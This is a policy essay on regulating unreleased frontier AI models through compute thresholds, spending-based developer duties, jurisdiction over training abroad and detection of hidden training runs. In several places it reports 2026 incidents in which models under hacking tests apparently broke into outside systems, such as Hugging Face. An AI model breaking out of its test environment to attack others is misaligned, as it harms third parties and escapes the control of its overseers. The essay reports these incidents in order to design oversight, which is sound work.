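Even a well-placed duty has no effect if a model was trained with too little compute to trigger it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

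According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the total includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, which California's SB 53 also counts. A model below 10^26 is not a frontier model under the statute, so the duties for frontier models don't apply to it, even if its developer has trained another model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have to give California a summary of the risks of using one internal model, but nothing for another that was almost as capable.

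Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, reached the same conclusion. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The threshold may be only part of the explanation, because SB 53's harm requirements would probably have excluded the break-in however large the model was. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

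A threshold of 10^26 may still cover the strongest internal models while missing others that can do a great deal of damage. Kaplan's statement concerns most of the released models, not all of them, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that the Mythos and Fable models may have used more compute. Unreleased models are also often the newest and largest a company has.

### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

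Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold each year.

They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They then related that score, C, to the model's training computation, F:

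C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with computation, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Llama models, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, which has the same effect on capability as using about 6 times as much computation (e^(0.297/0.168)).

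| Time from now | Computation for the same capability |
|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP |
| One year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

The last figure is only about one and a half times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The training run in Cases A to D is 20% above the Californian threshold, so at this rate a developer could train an equally capable model with less compute than the threshold a little over five weeks later.

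The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues got central figures from fourfold to twentyfold, depending on which Llama family they used, and their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also assumed the same rate for runs of every size, but Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large runs much more than small ones. The figures for two and three years ahead assume that the gains carry over to much smaller runs, so they deserve less confidence than the figure for next year.

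The same formula suggests that developers could avoid a threshold with little loss of capability. The California company could bring its run below 10^26 by training on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. By this estimate, its model would lose about 0.03 points of capability. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 points a year, so the loss would equal roughly three weeks of progress. A company that found the legal duties burdensome might accept that loss.

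The company would give up more by staying below the threshold permanently, but better algorithms would still raise its models' scores by about 0.3 points a year with no increase in compute. Over two years, that is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Split runs, distillation and computation after training

A developer can also split a training run among data centres with different operators. If the California company divided its run equally among three, each operator would supply only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A duty on operators would fail unless they shared records, but a duty on the developer would still apply because the developer can add up the total.

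Dividing the run over time works less well. Suppose the company stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, uses the model internally for six months and then trains it further. SB 53 counts the later training, so the model becomes a frontier model when the total passes 10^26. The company avoids the duties only for those six months, and only if it hadn't already planned to continue.

A harder case is a company that trains twelve specialised models with 10^25 FLOP each and uses software to send each request to the right one. Together they take as much computation as the original run, but no single model comes near the threshold. The company would lose some of the benefit of training one general model, which may be why companies don't normally build models this way. A legislature could add up the training compute of models designed to work as one system, but it would then have to define what counts as one system.

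Distillation further weakens the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. Under a 10^26 FLOP trigger, the company that keeps its teacher model private and sells the student in France would have duties for the teacher but not for the student. The gap is wider if the teacher belongs to someone else. The developer in Case C might collect millions of answers from a public American model and use them to train its own model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. It could then have a very capable unreleased model below both the Californian and European thresholds.

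Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because computation beyond their own training contributes to their abilities. A statute could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but a developer that copied another company's model would usually not know how much compute the teacher used. A statute could more simply test whether a developer trained its model largely on a covered model's answers, as the FRONTIER Act does for models under an emergency order.

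Developers can also use more computation after training. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers, which often improves the answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model. These models also had extra reinforcement learning, so computation during use explains only part of the improvement, but a training threshold does not count that computation.

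### Lowering the threshold

According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers begin at a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes its training is more efficient, and he considers that reasonable.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers and favor richer companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that this is about 100 times below the compute associated with leading models. Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison, since some models that advanced the frontier used less than a tenth of the 10^27 FLOP it implies.

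His concern about cost is more serious. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, compared with about $170 million for the run in Cases A to D. Many start-ups could afford the smaller run but not a large compliance department. Limiting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, deals with most of this problem, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous internal model.

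A lower threshold would also work only for a limited time. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, work that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^25 in about 15 months. At the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, this would take about seven months. A legislature could make the threshold fall automatically, but within a few years the law would cover large numbers of ordinary models whose developers had used less efficient methods. The duties would then have to be very light.

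### Testing what the model can do

Rules could depend on a model's abilities instead of its training compute. If a model can break into well-defended computers, it matters little whether its training took 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A capability test would also cover distilled models and could measure the benefit of giving a model more computing time per task.

A rule based only on test results cannot require good security from the first day of training, because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests can also miss abilities that appear once someone gives the model better tools. Testing is itself risky. Most of the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were measuring their models' hacking skills, so a law that required such tests would also have to require a properly isolated place to run them.

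Pretraining loss, which is available during training, measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower loss means a better model. Kaplan writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on loss. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms. But as Kaplan points out, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text to make their results comparable.

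A single score for general ability has a different weakness, because it can hide what a model is unusually good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. An internal model designed for hacking could therefore have an unremarkable general score.

The more promising approach uses compute to decide who has to test, and the test results to decide what else they must do. A run above 10^25 FLOP might require only notice, basic security and a test for a few dangerous abilities. Strict limits on internal use would apply only if the model had those abilities. This would spare most small developers the expensive duties, and occasional mistakes about whether a run crossed the threshold would matter less.

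Policymakers are considering rules that depend less on the size of a single training run. In November 2026, California published recommendations for mandatory standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes the standards as applying to all AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in companies among its principles for federal legislation. Neither set of proposals is law, and California's would still face the limits on state power over training runs abroad.

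### Limiting computation during use

Another response is to limit the compute a company uses to run its models or for AI research as a whole. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though single training runs have become a poorer guide to capability. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests limiting the total compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities. A company could not avoid such a limit by splitting a training run into smaller ones, because all of them would count.

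The limit needs a definition of capabilities work that companies can't easily get around. Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. They would exclude some safety research and access for outside users from the limit, so a company would have to sort its computation into categories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute, which would give regulators a starting point.

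How much a limit would slow a company is uncertain. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. In this model, if a company halved its research compute and kept its labour the same, progress would fall by about 27 percent. A company whose AI workers were improving quickly might soon make up for that reduction.

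These limits are aimed mainly at the power scenario, in which a company's AI keeps speeding up its own research. They would do less about a model that breaks into someone else's computers, because running a model takes much less computation than training it. The model in Cases A to D needs about 10^12 operations to write one token. If 5,000 copies each wrote 50 tokens a second nonstop for a year, they would use about 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the writing, or less than 7 percent of the original training run. Reading long documents would add to the total, but a few weeks of hacking by the same agents could fit under almost any limit that left room for ordinary research.

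## Would duties placed on the developer close the gap?

Duties on the developer could cover almost every unreleased model that a large company controls, including those trained abroad and those below any compute threshold. A US law of this kind would work in Cases A, B and D if Congress said clearly that it applied abroad and to companies the developer controls. It would not help in Case C, where only the developer's own country or Saudi Arabia could easily act.

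### A law triggered by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan make the main proposal, which they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as an individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only research and development on advanced models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts toward the threshold.

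This definition doesn't depend on whether the developer has customers, whether it releases a model or where the chips are, so a dollar spent on a training run in Riyadh counts as much as one spent in San Francisco. The amount in the definition is only an example, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a legislature could count only spending on computation or combine several tests.

The proposal leaves open what the duties would be. A company might only have to disclose facts about its riskiest activities, or it might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. Under the strictest option, inspectors would oversee the company as closely as they oversee a nuclear plant.

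One of their suggestions suits unreleased models particularly well. A company would regularly report whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was "training, storing, or deploying". This would cover the stored model in Case D, and would have covered OpenAI's Internal Model 1 during its training.

### Why regulate the company instead of the model?

One argument for placing duties on the developer is that training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and legislators can follow it more easily.

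A company-wide duty, such as reporting on all models every few months, also avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law requires a report on each new model, lawyers have to decide which of these changes count.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Each might pass its own safety test, but together they could be dangerous. A foreign government could also steal a training method that a company failed to protect and use it to build a powerful model.

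A trigger based on dangerous abilities would also let a developer avoid the law by not looking for those abilities. Under a spending trigger, a developer already has its duties before it tests anything, so a bad result doesn't bring it under the law.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. Internal models are like the bank's products in this respect. The danger to Hugging Face, for example, depended on how OpenAI isolated its tests as well as on what the model could do.

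### Objections to company-level rules

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argued for compute thresholds a few months before the Carnegie paper appeared. They think the special risks of advanced models come from the models and not from their creators, who vary widely. They would use compute as a first filter and then test capabilities. They also think training compute is hard to disguise.

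*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company-level tests could catch large firms that are only exploring AI. This is a good objection to tests based on headcount or total revenue, such as SB 53's revenue test taken alone, but a weak one to a test based on AI spending, since a supermarket chain trying out chatbots won't spend $1 billion on training them.

Spending is also hard to measure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out much of their work if rules counted only the final training process and ignored abandoned versions. It recommends counting all of a project's costs except those of work done only to reduce risks to society. That exception would give a company near the threshold a reason to describe its research as safety work, though a company spending $10 billion could not get under the threshold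 this way.

The size of the threshold matters more. Renting the chips for the run in Cases A to D costs about $170 million. A start-up could pay for that, spend several times as much on staff and experiments, and still stay under the $1 billion spending trigger, although a compute trigger would cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a hybrid that solves this problem, in which a company that trains even one model above 10^26 operations would owe duties for all its activities.

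Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, discuss the Carnegie proposal directly. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which such a law would cover. They see company-level rules as a foundation that needs other rules on top, and they give three reasons:

- The rules struggle with open-weight models and with development spread among many organisations.
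- Licensing could protect established companies from competitors.
- Companies might follow the required procedures without becoming any safer.

The last problem is the most serious for unreleased models, because outsiders have no product to compare with the paperwork. It is less serious for open-weight models, since their developers have released them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss dangerous models behind the frontier. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" to how the law should treat such models if they spread widely. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own.

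### Limits that companies have set for themselves

Some developers already apply company-wide rules to internal models, which suggests that such rules can work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered agents used only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier of AI capability. It also required safeguards during development for models with the most dangerous abilities. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that were very good at AI research.

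On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced two further limits at Anthropic. One is the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, though staff can use the model for other work during that time. The other is a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the main purpose of the delay was to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and that no incident prompted it.

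The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers this figure slightly too low. The effect seems small because Anthropic continued its other research, including much of the work that leads to better models.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to each successive model. If Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI took over more AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They got 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day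 one. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He calculates that even if disaster were six model generations away, and a wait at each one stopped all progress, the waits would delay it by 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt a longer wait unless its competitors do the same.

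Amodei wants the law to require more of everyone. He proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days and risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Under his proposal, the government could also block internal training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic's experiment will at least show whether a company can tell which models the rule covers and keep them out of one kind of research.

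Voluntary limits are much weaker evidence that companies will keep their promises when that becomes expensive. ARI, a US advocacy group, says all three leading AI companies have weakened or sidestepped their safety commitments in the past two years. One possible remedy is an industry body with legal powers. Lawfare describes one whose rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The executive branch was considering such a body in 2026.

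### A state's power over its own companies abroad

International law generally allows a state to regulate its nationals' conduct in other countries. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice described the traditional rule that a company has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The United States could therefore regulate the California company's training run in Riyadh.

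American courts also ask whether Congress meant a law to apply abroad. In the closest precedent, *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Co.* (1991), a US citizen working in Saudi Arabia for an American company said that it had discriminated against him. The Supreme Court held that the federal law on employment discrimination did not apply, even though both sides were American, because Congress had not clearly extended the law to work abroad.

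Congress changed the law later that year, and it now protects US citizens who work abroad for American employers or for foreign companies that American employers control. To decide whether one company controls another, courts consider whether the two have connected operations, common management, central control of labour relations, and common ownership or financial control. Congress could write a similar law for AI, replacing labour relations with decisions about research and security.

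Lawmakers should be careful about copying one exception from the discrimination law into an AI law. That exception excuses an employer if complying would violate the law of the country where the employee works. If the AI law included it, Saudi Arabia could cancel an American testing duty by prohibiting the tests, or prevent reporting by making the results secret. A bilateral agreement on an extended hub could rule this out in advance.

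The EU could use a similar basis. The GDPR applies to data processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. EU legislators could write the same rule for training, so that a developer run from Paris would have duties for a model it trained in Riyadh and never sold. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't use this basis.

### Four ways out

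A company could try to escape these duties by setting up a foreign subsidiary, forming a joint venture, hiring a contractor or moving abroad. Rules on affiliates (companies under common control) would stop some of these more easily than others.

| Way out | Would rules on affiliates and control stop it? | What could still escape? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign subsidiary | Yes | A subsidiary that the group has genuinely sold |
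| Joint venture with the host state | Yes, if control includes influence as well as majority ownership | A venture in which the company is only a passive investor |
| Contractor | Not by themselves | A model that the contractor trains for its own purposes |
| Relocation | Only while the parent company or its management stays | A company that moves its owners, managers and staff |

Without a rule on affiliates, a subsidiary can give its parent company real protection from liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent does not have to pay for pollution at its subsidiary's plant merely because it owns the subsidiary. A court can ignore the separation between the two companies ("pierce the corporate veil") if the parent has abused it. The parent is also liable if it ran the plant's polluting operations itself. An AI regulator relying on these rules would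 have to prove that the parent's staff in San Francisco had directed the training run.

A rule on affiliates removes that burden by making the parent responsible for any company it controls. It also stops a group from avoiding the $1 billion threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. If three subsidiaries each spend $400 million, each is below the threshold, but the group's total of $1.2 billion is above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier.

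Joint ventures are harder because the partners may share control. Suppose the California company owns 40 percent of a venture and a Saudi state fund owns the rest. A test based on majority ownership would not treat the company as controlling the venture. US banking law uses a broader test, under which a company controls a bank if it holds at least 25 percent of a class of voting shares, chooses most of the directors or has a controlling influence. The 40 percent stake would meet that test. A 20 percent stake might also meet it if the company supplied the training methods and the chief scientist.

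Even then, the Saudi fund could outvote the California company on safety. Under American anti-bribery law, a US-listed company that holds half or less of the votes in another firm only has to use its influence in good faith to get that firm to adopt proper accounting controls. The same standard for AI testing would be fair to the minority partner but would not guarantee any tests.

A stronger approach would regulate what the American partner contributes. US rules on nuclear technology require American companies and individuals to get authorisation before assisting certain foreign nuclear programmes, whether or not they own any part of them. An AI law could similarly prohibit a developer from sending engineers or training methods to a foreign venture that refused to test its models, whatever the developer's share in the venture.

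An independent contractor isn't an affiliate, so if the California company paid a Saudi firm to train a model to its specifications, it could argue that it hadn't trained the model itself. That argument has some force under SB 53, which applies to a person who "has trained" a frontier model, but much less under a duty triggered by spending, because the fee is money spent on AI development.

The law would also have to extend the company's duties to work that others do for it. France's 2017 duty of vigilance law is a precedent. It requires very large companies to plan for serious risks to people and the environment from their own activities, from companies they control, and from subcontractors and suppliers with which they have an established relationship. An AI law could require developers to write testing and security duties into their contracts. If the Saudi firm instead trained a model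 for itself and later sold the California company access, the Saudi firm would have an outside customer, and laws with market-entry triggers might apply.

Moving the company abroad is the most complete way for a developer to escape these duties, and the most expensive. A new registered office is not enough if the duties depend on where people run the business. In *De Beers v. Howe* (1906), a British court treated a diamond company registered in South Africa as resident in the UK for tax because its directors controlled it from London. US tax law also treats some companies that reincorporate abroad as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new one.

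These rules stop moves that happen only on paper, but they can't do much about a developer that really moves its leadership, researchers and investors to Riyadh. Such a company might lose employees who don't want to move, and the United States could restrict its access to chips. But if it moved anyway and did no business in America, it would be in the same position as the developer in Case C.

### Applying a developer trigger to Cases A to D

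Suppose Congress adopted the $1 billion trigger, applied it expressly to conduct abroad and included companies the developer controls. Suppose also that the California company spends $3 billion a year on AI research.

In Case A, the company would have duties for the model from the start of training, and those duties would continue when staff in San Francisco began to use it. The result would be the same in Case B. It would not matter that the model ran only in the zone, or whether it was "used in commerce" in the United States, a phrase that could cause trouble under the FRONTIER Act.

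Case D depends on a detail in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which counts only spending in the previous and current calendar years. If the company ran short of money and cut its research budget to $500 million, it would stop being a covered developer within about a year. The weights would still be in storage, and their theft would be just as dangerous. A legislature could fix this by making the security duties last as long as the company keeps any model it trained while it was a covered developer. If the company sold the weights, the duties would have to pass to the buyer.

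In Case C the developer could spend $50 billion and still have no duties, because neither the United States nor the EU can regulate it as one of its own companies. Its home state could regulate it on the basis of nationality, and Saudi Arabia could do so on the basis of territory, but both might prefer to attract AI companies.

### What cooperation between states would have to add

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem. In 1975 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed that no foreign bank should escape supervision, and divided responsibility between home and host countries. The agreement did not prevent the failure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and its managers were in London, and no single authority supervised the whole group.

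The Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. Under these standards, a capable home authority should supervise each international banking group as a whole, and a host country could restrict or refuse a bank whose home authority did not meet them.

Countries could adopt the same arrangement for AI. Each home state would require its large developers to test and secure all their models, wherever they trained them. A host state would refuse large training runs by developers from countries without such rules, or apply its own rules to those runs. Saudi Arabia could do this fairly easily in a virtual hub, since its draft law already requires it to approve each foreign state whose law may apply there. The developer in Case C would then have to follow its home state's rules or the host's, or train elsewhere.

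The arrangement would still fail if one country with enough chips stayed out and hosted its own developers. Koonin (2026) also argues that enforcement would be fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, because it is hard to verify what developers do. Supervisors missed a great deal in banks' accounts, and a training run leaves less to inspect than those accounts do.

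Competition is another obstacle. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage of acting first, because a developer with strict duties at home would know that its foreign competitors had similar ones.

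## How would a regulator learn that an unreleased model exists?

A regulator would most likely learn about an unreleased model from the developer or from someone who worked on it. Outside evidence can show that a data centre is running, but rarely what it is training. In 2026 the public heard about OpenAI's Internal Model 1 because OpenAI disclosed it after the break-in at Hugging Face, and about Anthropic's internal research model because Anthropic searched its own records. A model trained in a Saudi data zone would be much harder to detect if its developer did not disclose it.

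Kwon and Casper's January 2026 study compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal bill S. 2938. It found that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist under any of the four. The study also found that, in all four, it is often unclear whether or when the rules cover internal use, and reviews can't keep up with internal models that keep changing. Because the study compares legal texts, it doesn't show how companies or officials behave in practice. It also predates the final version of New York's law and omits Illinois, which has a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

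### Needing information to demand information

A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before it demands information, checks compliance and enforces the law. With an internal model, even that first step depends on facts that only the company has, such as how much computation it used and what its staff do with the model. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators often can't demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies.

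Kwon and Casper's clearest example is S. 2938. The Energy Department could demand a developer's code and weights only if it knew about the developer. A company could violate the bill by using a powerful internal model for years without the department noticing. Refusing to take part would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, though the department could fine only companies it had found. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they write that the bill has no way of enforcing its rules on purely internal systems.

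In the United States, a regulator with statutory power to demand records can use it before establishing that a law covers the company. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), a shoe company refused to give the Labor Department payroll records from certain plants, arguing that a federal law didn't cover them. The Supreme Court held that the department could demand the records first and decide about coverage afterwards. California's attorney general already has statutory power to demand records.

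In practice, regulators struggle to know whom to ask and what to ask for. The five to ten US firms at the frontier are well known, but regulators lack a list of their models. An investment bank that trains a model for its own traders is harder to spot, and the developer in Case C is even harder to spot.

### A model that changes between reports

Even a regulator that knows about a model may know only an old version of it. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its abilities may be very different, although no single change was large enough to report. California and New York let each company decide how much a model must change before the company has to disclose the change.

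Suppose a company promises to report whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 5 points. It makes 30 updates in a quarter, each adding 1 point. The score rises by 30 points, but the company never has to report anything. If it had to compare each version with the last one it reported, it would have to report again at the fifth update.

The company might report the rise in the next quarterly summary, but only if it had tested the model again. By then it might have several models to test, because staff can copy a model and adapt each copy to different work.

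The EU's Code of Practice calls for new assessments after certain events, such as a company giving a model more tools or more computation to use when it answers. This suits internal models better than a fixed schedule does, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

Quarterly summaries are also slow compared with training. The run in Cases A to D takes about 35 days on 100,000 chips, so it could start and finish between two summaries. California might not have received a summary covering the quarter when OpenAI began training Internal Model 1 until around the time Hugging Face announced the break-in.

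Kwon and Casper suggest that companies log every modification for inspectors to audit. A regulator with staff who could interpret the logs could see the total change, but the logs would not help with a model that the company had never mentioned.

### What the developer has to report

New York's registration duty partly solves the problem of finding developers. Under the rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the state will publish a list of developers that have filed, so competitors, journalists and employees can notice if one is missing. But the filing need not list any models, so the published list won't help them notice an undisclosed model.

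The state office could require companies to disclose unreleased models, because the rule lets it decide what else a filing must contain. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) also lets it consider additional reporting requirements. If it required a list of every frontier model, wherever the company trained it, leaving one out would be a false statement, which carries the same daily penalty as failing to file. A company might object that New York can't ask about models with no link to the state.

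Large developers have to register under New York's RAISE Act by January 1, 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The state's new AI oversight office is unlikely to check many filings closely at first, since it made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

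If developers had to give notice before training a model, a regulator would learn of it before it was finished. But the EU requires early notice only for models headed for the market, and President Trump revoked the US order that also covered internal models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that four would require an authority to approve training runs beforehand. A regulator could check a notice against the number of chips the company had reserved. If a company gave no notice, the regulator would have nothing to check, but a clear duty to give notice would at least give employees something definite to report.

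The quarterly summaries to California and New York are the most regular source of information on internal models. The developer writes them, no outsider has to verify them, and neither state receives the test results behind them. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that never assessed a model has nothing to summarise. That company might be breaking its own safety framework, but an official wouldn't know it from the summaries.

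*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out that no standard procedure exists for reporting on internal models. It proposes disclosures for models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. A standard form would let an official compare one quarter with the next and notice if a model disappeared, but not discover a model that the company had never reported.

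In November 2026, the Governor of California recommended independent testing during training. Such testing would also miss undisclosed models if testers see only the models a company shows them.

States could also compare the summaries they receive. New York may pass them to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share them through an existing platform for financial regulation. Comparing them would expose a company that told only one of the two states about a model, but not a company that told neither.

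If nothing goes wrong during a secret training run, the developer has no incident to report. Even theft of the model's weights may not count as an incident under the definition published by the New York State Senate. Late amendments to California's bill narrowed some types of incident to those that cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

Members of the public, including victims, can report incidents in New York too. But a victim usually sees only the attack, not the model behind it. Hugging Face, for example, knew that someone had broken in before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models.

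### People who know about the run

Many people would know about a training run of this size. Engineers would write the code, managers would rent the chips, accountants would pay about $170 million for them, and technicians would maintain them in the zone. Any of these people could tell a regulator, who could then check their account against invoices and logs.

SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes the accountants and most of the engineers. The Legislature removed contractors from the bill late in the process, so a technician employed by the Saudi provider has no protection under the statute. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

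California's general labour law protects more employees, because it covers those who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But training a model in secret is not itself a violation. The employee would need reason to believe that the company had left the model out of a report that should have included it. Reports on internal use are confidential, so even an engineer who knew all about the training run might not know what the legal department had told the state.

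New York's law has no whistleblower provisions equivalent to California's, according to Kwon and Casper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that American protections tend to be weaker for private employees than for public ones, and private companies build most of these models. In the EU, people can complain to a market surveillance authority about violations of the AI Act, but this would help the European staff in Case B only if the Act covered the model.

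### Cloud operators and chip records

In a virtual hub, the Saudi operator's contract and bills would name the California developer. A regulator could compare those bills with the developer's figures, so operators' records are probably the best check on a developer that lies. But no current US law requires a Saudi operator to report the training run.

Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of where chips are and five include reports on how much computation people use. Only two would require computing providers to check who their customers are, which is what a regulator would most need to know to find an unreleased model.

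Chip records already identify owners fairly well. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of them, partly because it looked only for large sites. The 100,000 chips in this example are about half a percent of the total. Even a perfect registry would list the Saudi provider as their owner but would not show that a California company had rented them for five weeks.

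### Satellites and power meters

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) distinguishes finding all the chips that could train a model from confirming that known chips are doing what their operator declared. Satellites and electricity records help mainly with finding chips. In a data zone, everyone may know where the chips are, so the harder task is working out what they are doing.

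Satellite images are a reliable way to find large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because a site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers that look out of place on a modest building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

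The run in Cases A to D would draw at least 100 megawatts, ten times the size at which satellite detection works well, but that margin may not last. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), chips each year do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If the computation needed for the same capability also falls by a factor of six each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then a year later a developer could train an equally capable model in the same 35 days with about 10 megawatts.

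Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings, because a developer could also spread a training run across several sites. Each group of 5,000 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, and many existing data centres could host that many.

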